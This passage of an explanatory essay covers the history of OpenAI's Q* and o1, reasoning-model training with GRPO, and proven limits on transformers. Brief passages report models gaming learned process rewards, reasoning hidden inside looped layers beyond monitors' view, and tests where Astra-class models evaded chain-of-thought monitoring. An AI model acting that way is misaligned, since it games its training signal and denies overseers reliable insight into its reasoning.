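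The link between Q* and Strawberry comes from journalists. Reuters revealed the Strawberry project in July 2024 and wrote that it had formerly been called Q*. Its report, which ran as The Star's *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology* (2024), relied on one person familiar with the project and on internal documents that Reuters had reviewed. In *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025), Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch also described a 2023 breakthrough that OpenAI first called Q* and then Strawberry, and he credited much of the groundwork to a team called MathGen. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* described Q-Star, Strawberry and o1 as stages of one approach that Jerry Tworek had worked on before he left OpenAI, though that description is The Decoder's own and not a quotation from Tworek.

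Three outlets agree, but the later two may have repeated what most people in the field already believed. There is first-hand confirmation of MathGen, since Alex Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that he was on a team of that name. The name matches the "Math Gen" group in Reuters' November 2023 story. Wei was talking about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he didn't address Q* in that remark.

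### What the researchers themselves have said

The best first-hand account of 2023 comes from Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the two people The Information named as builders of Q*. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called "RLSlow". These results persuaded his team that larger training runs would work, "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to reason in their own chains of thought. He and "Szymon", presumably Szymon Sidor, the other researcher The Information named, spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people.

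Pachocki's essay does not mention Q* or Strawberry, but the people, the year and the subject all match The Information's account. RLSlow was therefore probably either Q* under another name or a closely related project. The essay also calls for caution about AI development, and a story about a sobering night at the office helps make that case, so the date and project name seem more trustworthy than the description of the mood.

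Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, described a similar moment on the podcast but did not say when it happened. His team had built several "bespoke systems" for mathematics, and a model trained with the method that led to o1 outscored all of them. When he read the model's chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and go back to find another path. He had not expected this from a network that only predicts one token after another.

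Noam Brown, whose hiring had encouraged the guesses about search in 2023, said on the same podcast that he too became convinced around that time. He also said o1 was not "an overnight thing" and that much of the research behind it had failed. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, likewise said the company had worked on reasoning for years. These accounts are consistent with a long research programme that produced one memorable result partway through.

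The researchers said little about the method. Ilge Akkaya said that OpenAI had trained the o1 models with reinforcement learning "to be able to think".

### What was already public in 2023

Brown explained the appeal of the approach with a Sudoku puzzle, which is hard to solve but easy to check. He called this a gap between generating and verifying, and several published papers had already used it.

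The verifier experiment described earlier came from Cobbe and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a language model write 100 solutions to each practice problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict that label. Labelling was easy because nobody had to read the steps, but a solution with two errors that cancelled out counted as correct. When the verifier chose among several attempts at a problem, accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts and then began to fall, apparently because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

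In that experiment the verifier only chose among answers and did not improve the model that wrote them. In *STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own successful reasoning. The model wrote a chain of thought for each question, and they kept only the chains that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there. They then trained the original model on the successful chains and repeated the process with the improved version. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 10.7%, against 5.8% for the same model trained to give answers directly. Both scores are low by later standards, but training on its own reasoning had nearly doubled the model's accuracy. In July 2024, one of Reuters' sources compared Strawberry to this method.

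*Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI published in May 2023 with Lightman as lead author, compared two ways of judging a solution. An outcome reward model, such as Cobbe's verifier, learns from whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from labels on each step. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct. Four steps rated at 0.95 give a score of 0.81. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, even if the final answer is right.

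They then had a model derived from GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH set and let each judge pick one:

| How the final solution was picked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

This result clearly favored step-by-step checking and helps explain why so many outsiders guessed that Q* combined a process reward model with search. But the paper tested judges that choose among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote those solutions, so the result does not show that process rewards are the better training signal.

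### One round of training

OpenAI has not published o1's training algorithm. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model that performed about as well as o1. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), came from an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematics and is simple enough to work through by hand.

Take one problem with a known answer. The model writes a group of answers to it, say eight, each with its own chain of thought. The eight attempts differ because the software draws tokens at random. A program then compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (For programming problems it runs the code against tests. DeepSeek also gave a small reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format, which this example ignores.)

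Suppose two of the eight are correct. The next step is to work out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

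The algorithm now adjusts the network's weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. It does this by increasing

average over i of min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·D

ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the adjusted network divided by its probability under the network that generated it. At the start, every ρᵢ is 1. The clip function keeps the ratio within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more probable, which prevents one lucky group from changing the network too much. D measures how far the network has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

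The model then writes new answers with its new weights, and the cycle repeats for thousands of rounds across many problems, without anyone ever showing the model a worked solution.

Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, the update reinforces those too. Over many groups, training should favor the habits that usually accompany success. The size of the advantages also changes as the model improves. If seven answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer gets only +0.38, while the single failure gets −2.65. If all eight are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

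In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues identified two flaws in this recipe. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. DeepSeek's way of averaging over an answer's length also penalises long wrong answers too lightly per token, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. Longer chains of thought during training are therefore not always a sign of deeper reasoning.

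### What it achieved, and what DeepSeek could not get to work

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained network, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
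|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | not given here |
| o1 | 74% | 83% |
| R1-Zero before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | not given here |
| R1-Zero after reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 86.7% |

The o1 and GPT-4o figures are OpenAI's own, and the R1-Zero figures come from DeepSeek's first preprint. The test had only 30 problems that year, so the difference between 71% and 74% is about one problem. The rise from 15.6% to 71.0% is far too big to dismiss that way, and the network's architecture and pretraining did not change. During training, R1-Zero also began to stop and re-examine its work, much as Lightman had seen at OpenAI. Liu and colleagues later found that the pretrained network sometimes did this already, so training may have made a rare behavior common.

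Scores like these don't show how oddly uneven a model's performance can be. Lightman recalled that at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, o1 got half credit on a problem most human contestants did badly on, but made almost no progress on one they found easy.

DeepSeek was unusually open about its failures, which included an attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. The researchers split answers into smaller parts and guided the search with a value model trained to estimate how promising a partial solution was. Text has far more possible continuations at each step than Go has legal moves, and when the researchers capped how far the search could branch, it got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train.

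DeepSeek also had disappointing results with process reward models. In general reasoning, a single step is often hard to define, and checking whether it is correct is hard to automate and expensive to do by hand. When the reward came from a learned model, the network being trained also learned to score well without reasoning well. DeepSeek still thought process rewards were useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had shown in 2023, and it did not claim that either approach was hopeless.

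These failures show that a model can reach o1's level on this test without tree search, although they cannot reveal what another company did. Statements by OpenAI's researchers also suggest that o1 did not rely on tree search. On the podcast, Brown contrasted o1 with AlphaGo, saying that tree search had suited Go but did not work for poker, whereas o1's way of thinking for longer was general. Pachocki explains that since o1, OpenAI has tried to reward only the outcome of the reasoning and not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. This was also his main reason for hiding o1's chain of thought from users. Routinely scoring each step with a process reward model would be hard to reconcile with that approach, although he does not say what the team tried in 2023.

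### Does the training create ability?

R1-Zero could solve some AIME problems before any reinforcement learning, so the training may add no new reasoning. It may only make the model produce on its first attempt a solution it could already have produced on its hundredth.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

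pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example shows how the measure can reverse a ranking. A base model, meaning the network before reinforcement learning, solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. On a single attempt, the trained model scores 63% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores 99.4% and the trained model 70%.

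Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base and trained versions from several model families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base versions caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly sharpen abilities gained in pretraining.

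*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved by about 21 percentage points on a set of MATH problems even when it was trained with random rewards, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so most of the gain from them must have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. The effect largely disappeared in models from other families, so Qwen results alone are a poor basis for general conclusions.

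The obvious weakness of the pass@k argument is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that picked among them at random would have about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and generally found at least one with valid reasoning. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if another model judged the chain of thought correct as well as the answer. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k on recent AIME problems, though that result depends on how well the judging model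 can spot bad reasoning.

Nvidia researchers made a more direct reply in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too narrow a range of tasks, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the reference version so that the drift penalty would not stall learning. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks, pass@k at large k barely moved or even fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment did not begin from a purely pretrained network.

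The two results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) built artificial reasoning problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but not out of reach. This is expected from the arithmetic of GRPO, in which a group with no correct answers produces no learning signal. But a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can learn to solve it reliably, which can then bring a harder problem within reach.

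Greater reliability is also a substantial gain, because someone with an unsolved problem has no answer key to identify the one good solution among 256. For that person, a model whose success rate rises from 2% to 90% has in practice gained the ability to solve the problem. The pass@k results matter much more for predicting where training will stall. If reinforcement learning mostly works at the edge of what a model learned in pretraining, then improving reinforcement learning alone should bring diminishing returns.

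The accounts that OpenAI's researchers gave in 2026 are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Pachocki used the word "unlocking" to describe what the 2023 results did to pretrained models. He also reports that better pretraining has made newer models much smarter even when they write no chain of thought. According to The Decoder, Tworek had expected scaled-up reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI but found it less powerful than he had believed. Both men were speaking from experience at one company, and neither offered measurements that would distinguish new abilities from better use of existing ones.

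### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published much less about its newest reasoning model than DeepSeek did about R1. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no training recipe.

The one technical detail that attracted attention came from a leak. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of its reasoning visible. The technique is called "recurrent depth" or "looped transformer". Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thought the excitement was overdone and explained the idea using a small open model called Nanbeige4.2-3B. Its data pass through the same 22 layers twice, so it does as much computation as a 44-layer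 network but stores the weights of only 22.

Looping lets a model do more work on each token before it writes anything. Some of what would otherwise appear in the chain of thought could then happen inside the network, where people cannot read it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* that OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. That reply more or less confirms that Astra uses it. Kahn describes the method as a way to save computing power. Running the layers twice does not save any by itself, so a saving would have to come from something else, such as a smaller network or shorter chains of thought.

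It is unclear how many loops Astra uses. Pachocki wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a guide on a software vendor's site. An outsider used this to guess three or four loops in a forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* The guess has little support, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Huginn, an academic model, has run with 64 loops. Pachocki has promised more details about Astra.

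If his figure is right, Astra probably still does much of its reasoning in its written chain of thought, and it is more a development of the o1 approach than a replacement for it. OpenAI's safety tests show that models of Astra's class can sometimes evade the company's monitoring of their chains of thought when testers instruct them to, though apparently only on tasks that need less reasoning.

### The Q* claims after o1

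Later evidence strongly supports the least dramatic of the November 2023 claims. OpenAI had a research effort on mathematical reasoning, and in 2023 it produced a result that senior people considered momentous. The Information's description, which emphasized test-time compute and Pachocki and Sidor, has held up particularly well. Reuters' reference to "grade-school" mathematics remains puzzling. OpenAI has still not published a test score for Q*, and Lightman recalled only that the new method beat his team's earlier systems.

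Pachocki's essay also makes the reported alarm more believable, because he was one of the leading researchers and says he spent a night in 2023 wondering how to warn people. His account doesn't show that anyone wrote to the board, though, and neither he nor the researchers on the podcast mention such a letter.

Brown's contrast with AlphaGo, OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning, and DeepSeek's success without tree search all count against the guess about A*, at least for the version of the work that became o1. Q-learning is harder to rule out. GRPO does not estimate the value of each action as Q-learning does, but OpenAI may have used a different algorithm, and the term "reinforcement learning" covers both GRPO and Q-learning. The name Q* is still unexplained.

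Those inside OpenAI who believed the work was a breakthrough towards AGI were right that it would matter well beyond grade-school maths. Whether it leads to AGI depends partly on how far the training carries over to work that nobody can check automatically. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers hope the models' habit of finding and fixing their own errors will transfer from mathematics to fields such as biology and materials science. Pachocki concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Tworek now thinks that AGI will also need the ability to perceive more than text, as well as continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after the main training ends, but he still expects AGI by 2029.

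## What mathematical proofs say about transformer limits

Theorists have proved several limits on transformers, and people sometimes cite them as proof that scaling cannot produce AGI even in principle. Most of the theorems describe a transformer that must give its answer in the first token after reading its input, which is more restricted than the models people use. A few apply to every computer, and probably to people as well.

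### What a network can compute in one pass

Each layer of a transformer works on all positions at once, so a network with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of computation whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Theorists compare such a network with a circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates from input to output stays within a fixed limit as n grows. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that many simple processors working in parallel can solve in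 a fixed number of steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it stores each number with about log n bits, which is enough to point to any position in an input of length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain the basic idea of such proofs. One replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and connects these circuits into a larger one. The larger circuit needs majority gates because the attention step averages n numbers, and it has a fixed depth because the transformer has a fixed number of layers.

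More precise arithmetic would not remove the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that it holds even at far higher precision than is practical. Real networks use less, typically 16 or 32 bits per number however long the input is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a fixed number of bits, a network answering in one pass cannot even determine whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of 1s.

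The best-known problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ is tracking the order of five objects as they are shuffled. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes it with balls. Suppose five balls stand in a row, and someone swaps the balls in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball that began in place 5 ends in place 3. A person can follow any number of swaps by keeping track of the current order. A network that must answer at once has to combine the whole list of swaps within its fixed number of layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and TC⁰ allows only a fixed number.

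Some problems have a shortcut. If each instruction either flips a light switch or leaves it alone, the order doesn't matter, so counting the flips is enough. The order does matter when the instructions shuffle five objects, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking them is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to log n. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other tracking problem in NC¹ can be converted into one about shuffling five objects. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the five-object problem, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

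Most complexity theorists believe that the classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues point out that no problem solvable in polynomial time is known to lie outside TC⁰. The claim that a transformer cannot track five shuffled balls in one pass therefore depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

Under that assumption, more natural tasks are out of reach too. Merrill and colleagues proved that following a chess game is as hard as the five-ball problem if the record gives only the starting and finishing square of each move. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) makes a similar connection for tracking objects in video.

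How much this matters depends on how long a list has to be before the network fails. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated input lengths that a network of a given depth can definitely handle. Their result covers every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading from left to right, including the five-ball problem. Thirty-two layers are enough for inputs of 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires only about four more layers. So an 80-layer network with suitable weights could track far more swaps than anyone is likely to type.

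This result is also relevant to the looped design that OpenAI has reportedly used in Astra. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a looped transformer can solve these problems for inputs of any length n if the number of loops grows in proportion to log n. A network with a fixed number of loops is equivalent to a deeper network and remains in TC⁰.

The TC⁰ limit applies to a transformer answering in one pass without tools. A system with a Python interpreter can avoid it by running the swaps as a program. Merrill and colleagues proved that the limit also holds for S4 and Mamba, two proposed alternatives to transformers. The recurrent neural network, an older design, handles the five-ball problem with a single layer because it updates a running state after each token. But these updates cannot run in parallel, which makes the network hard to train at large scale.

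Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that a general trade-off might give any design as parallel as the transformer similar limits, though they called the idea speculative. The 2024 paper describes a modified state-space model that learned the five-object problem with one layer and was still about as easy to run in parallel as similar models, so the trade-off may be milder than they first thought. It was not yet known whether the modification would work in a large language model.

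### Looking up one fact through another

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption but covers only a single attention layer. The limit concerns function composition, which means computing f(g(x)). In their example, a model is given a list of each person's mother and a list of each mother's profession, then asked "What is the profession of John's mother?" Here g finds the mother and f finds her profession.

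Suppose each list has n entries, the layer has H attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), each head puts out d numbers, and each number has p bits. The layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof uses three imaginary people. Xavier knows that the question is about John, Grace has the list of mothers, and Faye has the list of professions. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send him "Helen". Faye does not know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she must send her whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits.

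In the network, the position that holds the question is in Xavier's situation. Each head provides only a weighted sum of the second list, which takes d numbers, and one more number for the total weight, so all the heads together send H(d + 1)p bits. If that is too few, two different lists of professions will produce the same message, and the layer will answer some question about one of them incorrectly.

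For a hypothetical layer with 100 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, the message holds 206,400 bits. The layer must fail on some questions once the lists have about 15,000 entries. With 30,000 entries, the theorem implies that it answers at least 18% of questions wrongly, averaged over all possible lists.

LLMs have dozens of layers, so a second layer could look up Helen after the first has found her. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper networks have the same weakness, but their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was a handful of mistakes by LLMs. A model can also write "John's mother is Helen" and then look up Helen's profession, but Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer would need to write far more intermediate text for long chains of lookups. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the original bound to one-layer state-space models. These limits don't apply to a system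 that can query a database.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, managed to prove an unconditional limit for more than one layer. Their task strings together L lookups, each depending on the result of the last. A network with L layers fails if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

while one more layer makes the task easy even for a very small network. This was the first unconditional result of its kind for multi-layer decoders, the type of transformer behind most LLMs, and it shows that depth can matter enormously as inputs grow without limit. But the exponent shrinks so fast that the bound has no force at realistic sizes. For two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. Any real network has an Hdp in the thousands or more, so the theorem rules out no LLM in use.

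### What changes when the model writes down its steps

In the five-ball example, a model that uses chain of thought can write down the new order after each swap. Each pass then has to apply only one swap, however long the list of swaps is.

Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens. The model writes the output of one gate at a time. Attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs, and the feed-forward step combines them. The tokens have to carry results, which is how Li and colleagues explain an earlier experiment in which a model told to write a row of dots did no better than one that answered immediately.

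Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that chain of thought lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably could not solve otherwise. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how the range of solvable problems depends on the number of steps:

| Tokens written before answering an input of n tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
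|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | The five-ball problem at any length, and everything else a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The exact match with P depends on a somewhat idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers between layers. The last row of the table comes from other work. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit its result for ordinary softmax attention to a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues.

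Such proofs typically have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, so it uses the text it has generated as memory. At each step it adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current place on the tape. It then finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what the machine wrote.

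The TC⁰ theorem therefore does not support the claim that there is some kind of step-by-step reasoning that a reasoning model cannot do in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their limit would not hold for a model that reads its own earlier output. The remaining limit is the amount of computation required. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million tokens, far beyond the context windows of about 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. Each step also takes work for a computer or a person with pencil and paper, although a conventional program needs much less computation per step than a large network does.

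### Whether training finds the solution

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Li and colleagues' construction also allows a different network for each input length, whereas companies train one network for all lengths.

Li and colleagues tested the difference by training small transformers from scratch on an endless supply of artificial problems. On five-object shuffles without chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five places. With chain of thought, the models learned the task. To check whether the extra information they received during training explained the improvement, the researchers gave another group the same intermediate results as training targets but required immediate answers. That group also did poorly, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra steps of computation.

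In this experiment, though, the researchers had designed the chains of thought. Discovering useful steps through reinforcement learning is harder, because the model must first produce a successful attempt by chance.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal found that the depth a transformer needed to learn hard tracking problems closely matched the depth their theory predicted. But in the 2024 study, transformers and state-space models also did worse than recurrent networks on easier tracking problems, which no theorem rules out for them. An LLM's failure at a puzzle therefore does not by itself show that it has hit a mathematical limit.

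The proven limits mostly concern exact answers on every input, so a network that cannot meet that standard may still be right nearly all the time.

### Do small errors ruin long answers?

Yann LeCun has used a much simpler calculation to argue that models which write one token after another are doomed. (He also argues that text teaches too little about the physical world.) Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

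(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, this gives 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions hold for real models.

Errors need not be independent. A model might answer 98% of questions perfectly, while on the other 2% each token has a 50% chance of being wrong. Its average error rate per token is still 1%, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, but about 98% of its 500-token answers are correct. The same average error rate can therefore make nearly all answers wrong or nearly all of them correct, depending on how the errors cluster.

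An error also need not be fatal. If the model notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes, the rate of fatal errors drops from 1% to 0.05% per token, and a 500-token answer succeeds with probability 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. At 10,000 tokens, though, the figure is back below 1%. Repeated checks help much more. If each of three independent checks misses 5% of errors, only about one error in 8,000 gets through, and even a 50,000-token answer succeeds about 94% of the time. But the checks may not be independent, since a model that rereads its own work may overlook the same mistake three times. A proof checker or a set of program tests is more likely to catch what the model missed.

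Reasoning models are strong evidence against the simple version of the argument that errors compound with each token. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for o1's chain of thought. If each token had a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of completing a chain that long without one would be about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹. But reasoning models go back and correct themselves, as Lightman saw at OpenAI and DeepSeek found with R1-Zero.

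LeCun's formula applies to any agent that works in steps. A person who made an unnoticed, fatal mistake in 1% of steps would also fail at nearly every 500-step task. The formula is a good reason to measure how often a system catches its errors, but it does not show that LLMs have a defect unique to them.

### Is learning to behave like a human intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued for a much broader conclusion. They imagined an engineer who has ideal machine-learning methods and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She wants a program of limited size, which only has to respond as a human might somewhat more often than chance. They argued that no method can reliably find such a program in a feasible amount of time, because one that did could also solve problems that complexity theorists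 believe to be intractable.

In a reply the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy objected to the proof's assumption that the method must cope with essentially arbitrary patterns of situations and responses in the data, including ones built to be as hard as possible to learn. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the patterns that a given learning system learns easily.

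His objection seems to refute the claim as stated, because the argument uses no facts about humans. Replacing "human" with "thermostat" gives the same conclusion, even though a very simple program can learn to imitate a thermostat. The argument still shows that no efficient method can learn every possible pattern. That limit applies to any learner, including a child, and tools do not remove it. It does not settle whether the patterns that matter for AGI are learnable.

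### Is hallucination unavoidable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any answer from a model that differs from the correct one. Their proof uses diagonalisation, which starts by listing all possible models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ answers, the correct answer to s₂ as something other than what h₂ answers, and so on down the list. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and in a slightly more elaborate version, every model is wrong infinitely often.

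The theorem applies to anything that works by computation. That includes a model with a calculator added and, if human thought is a kind of computation, people. But the theorem guarantees errors only about a set of facts constructed to defeat the models, and it gives no error rate for medicine or law. Its definition of hallucination also includes answering "I don't know", which is not how most people use the word.

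Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining naturally produces some false statements because certain facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

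According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination persists after further training largely because most tests reward guessing. A model that is 25% sure of an answer would score an average of 0.25 points by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, the guess would be worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points on average, and the model would do better not to answer unless it was more than 75% sure.

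They conclude that hallucinations in this sense are avoidable. A system that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem, because a system that cannot know everything can still decline to answer. The lower bound on errors applies to a pretrained network that always answers. A search engine can supply the missing birthday, and a person who had to guess it would make the same kind of mistake.

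### Proving that a system is AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He then argues that no computable procedure for certifying AGI can be both sound (never approving a system that falls short) and complete (never rejecting one that qualifies). The argument resembles Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

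Such a limit would also apply to human examiners if they too follow computable procedures, but it would not prevent anyone from building AGI. It matters less for a particular LLM than for programs in general, because Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever on unlimited inputs. A frozen network with a finite context window and a fixed limit on its output has only finitely many possible inputs, so an examiner could in principle test them all. In practice there are far too many, so examiners have to rely on samples.

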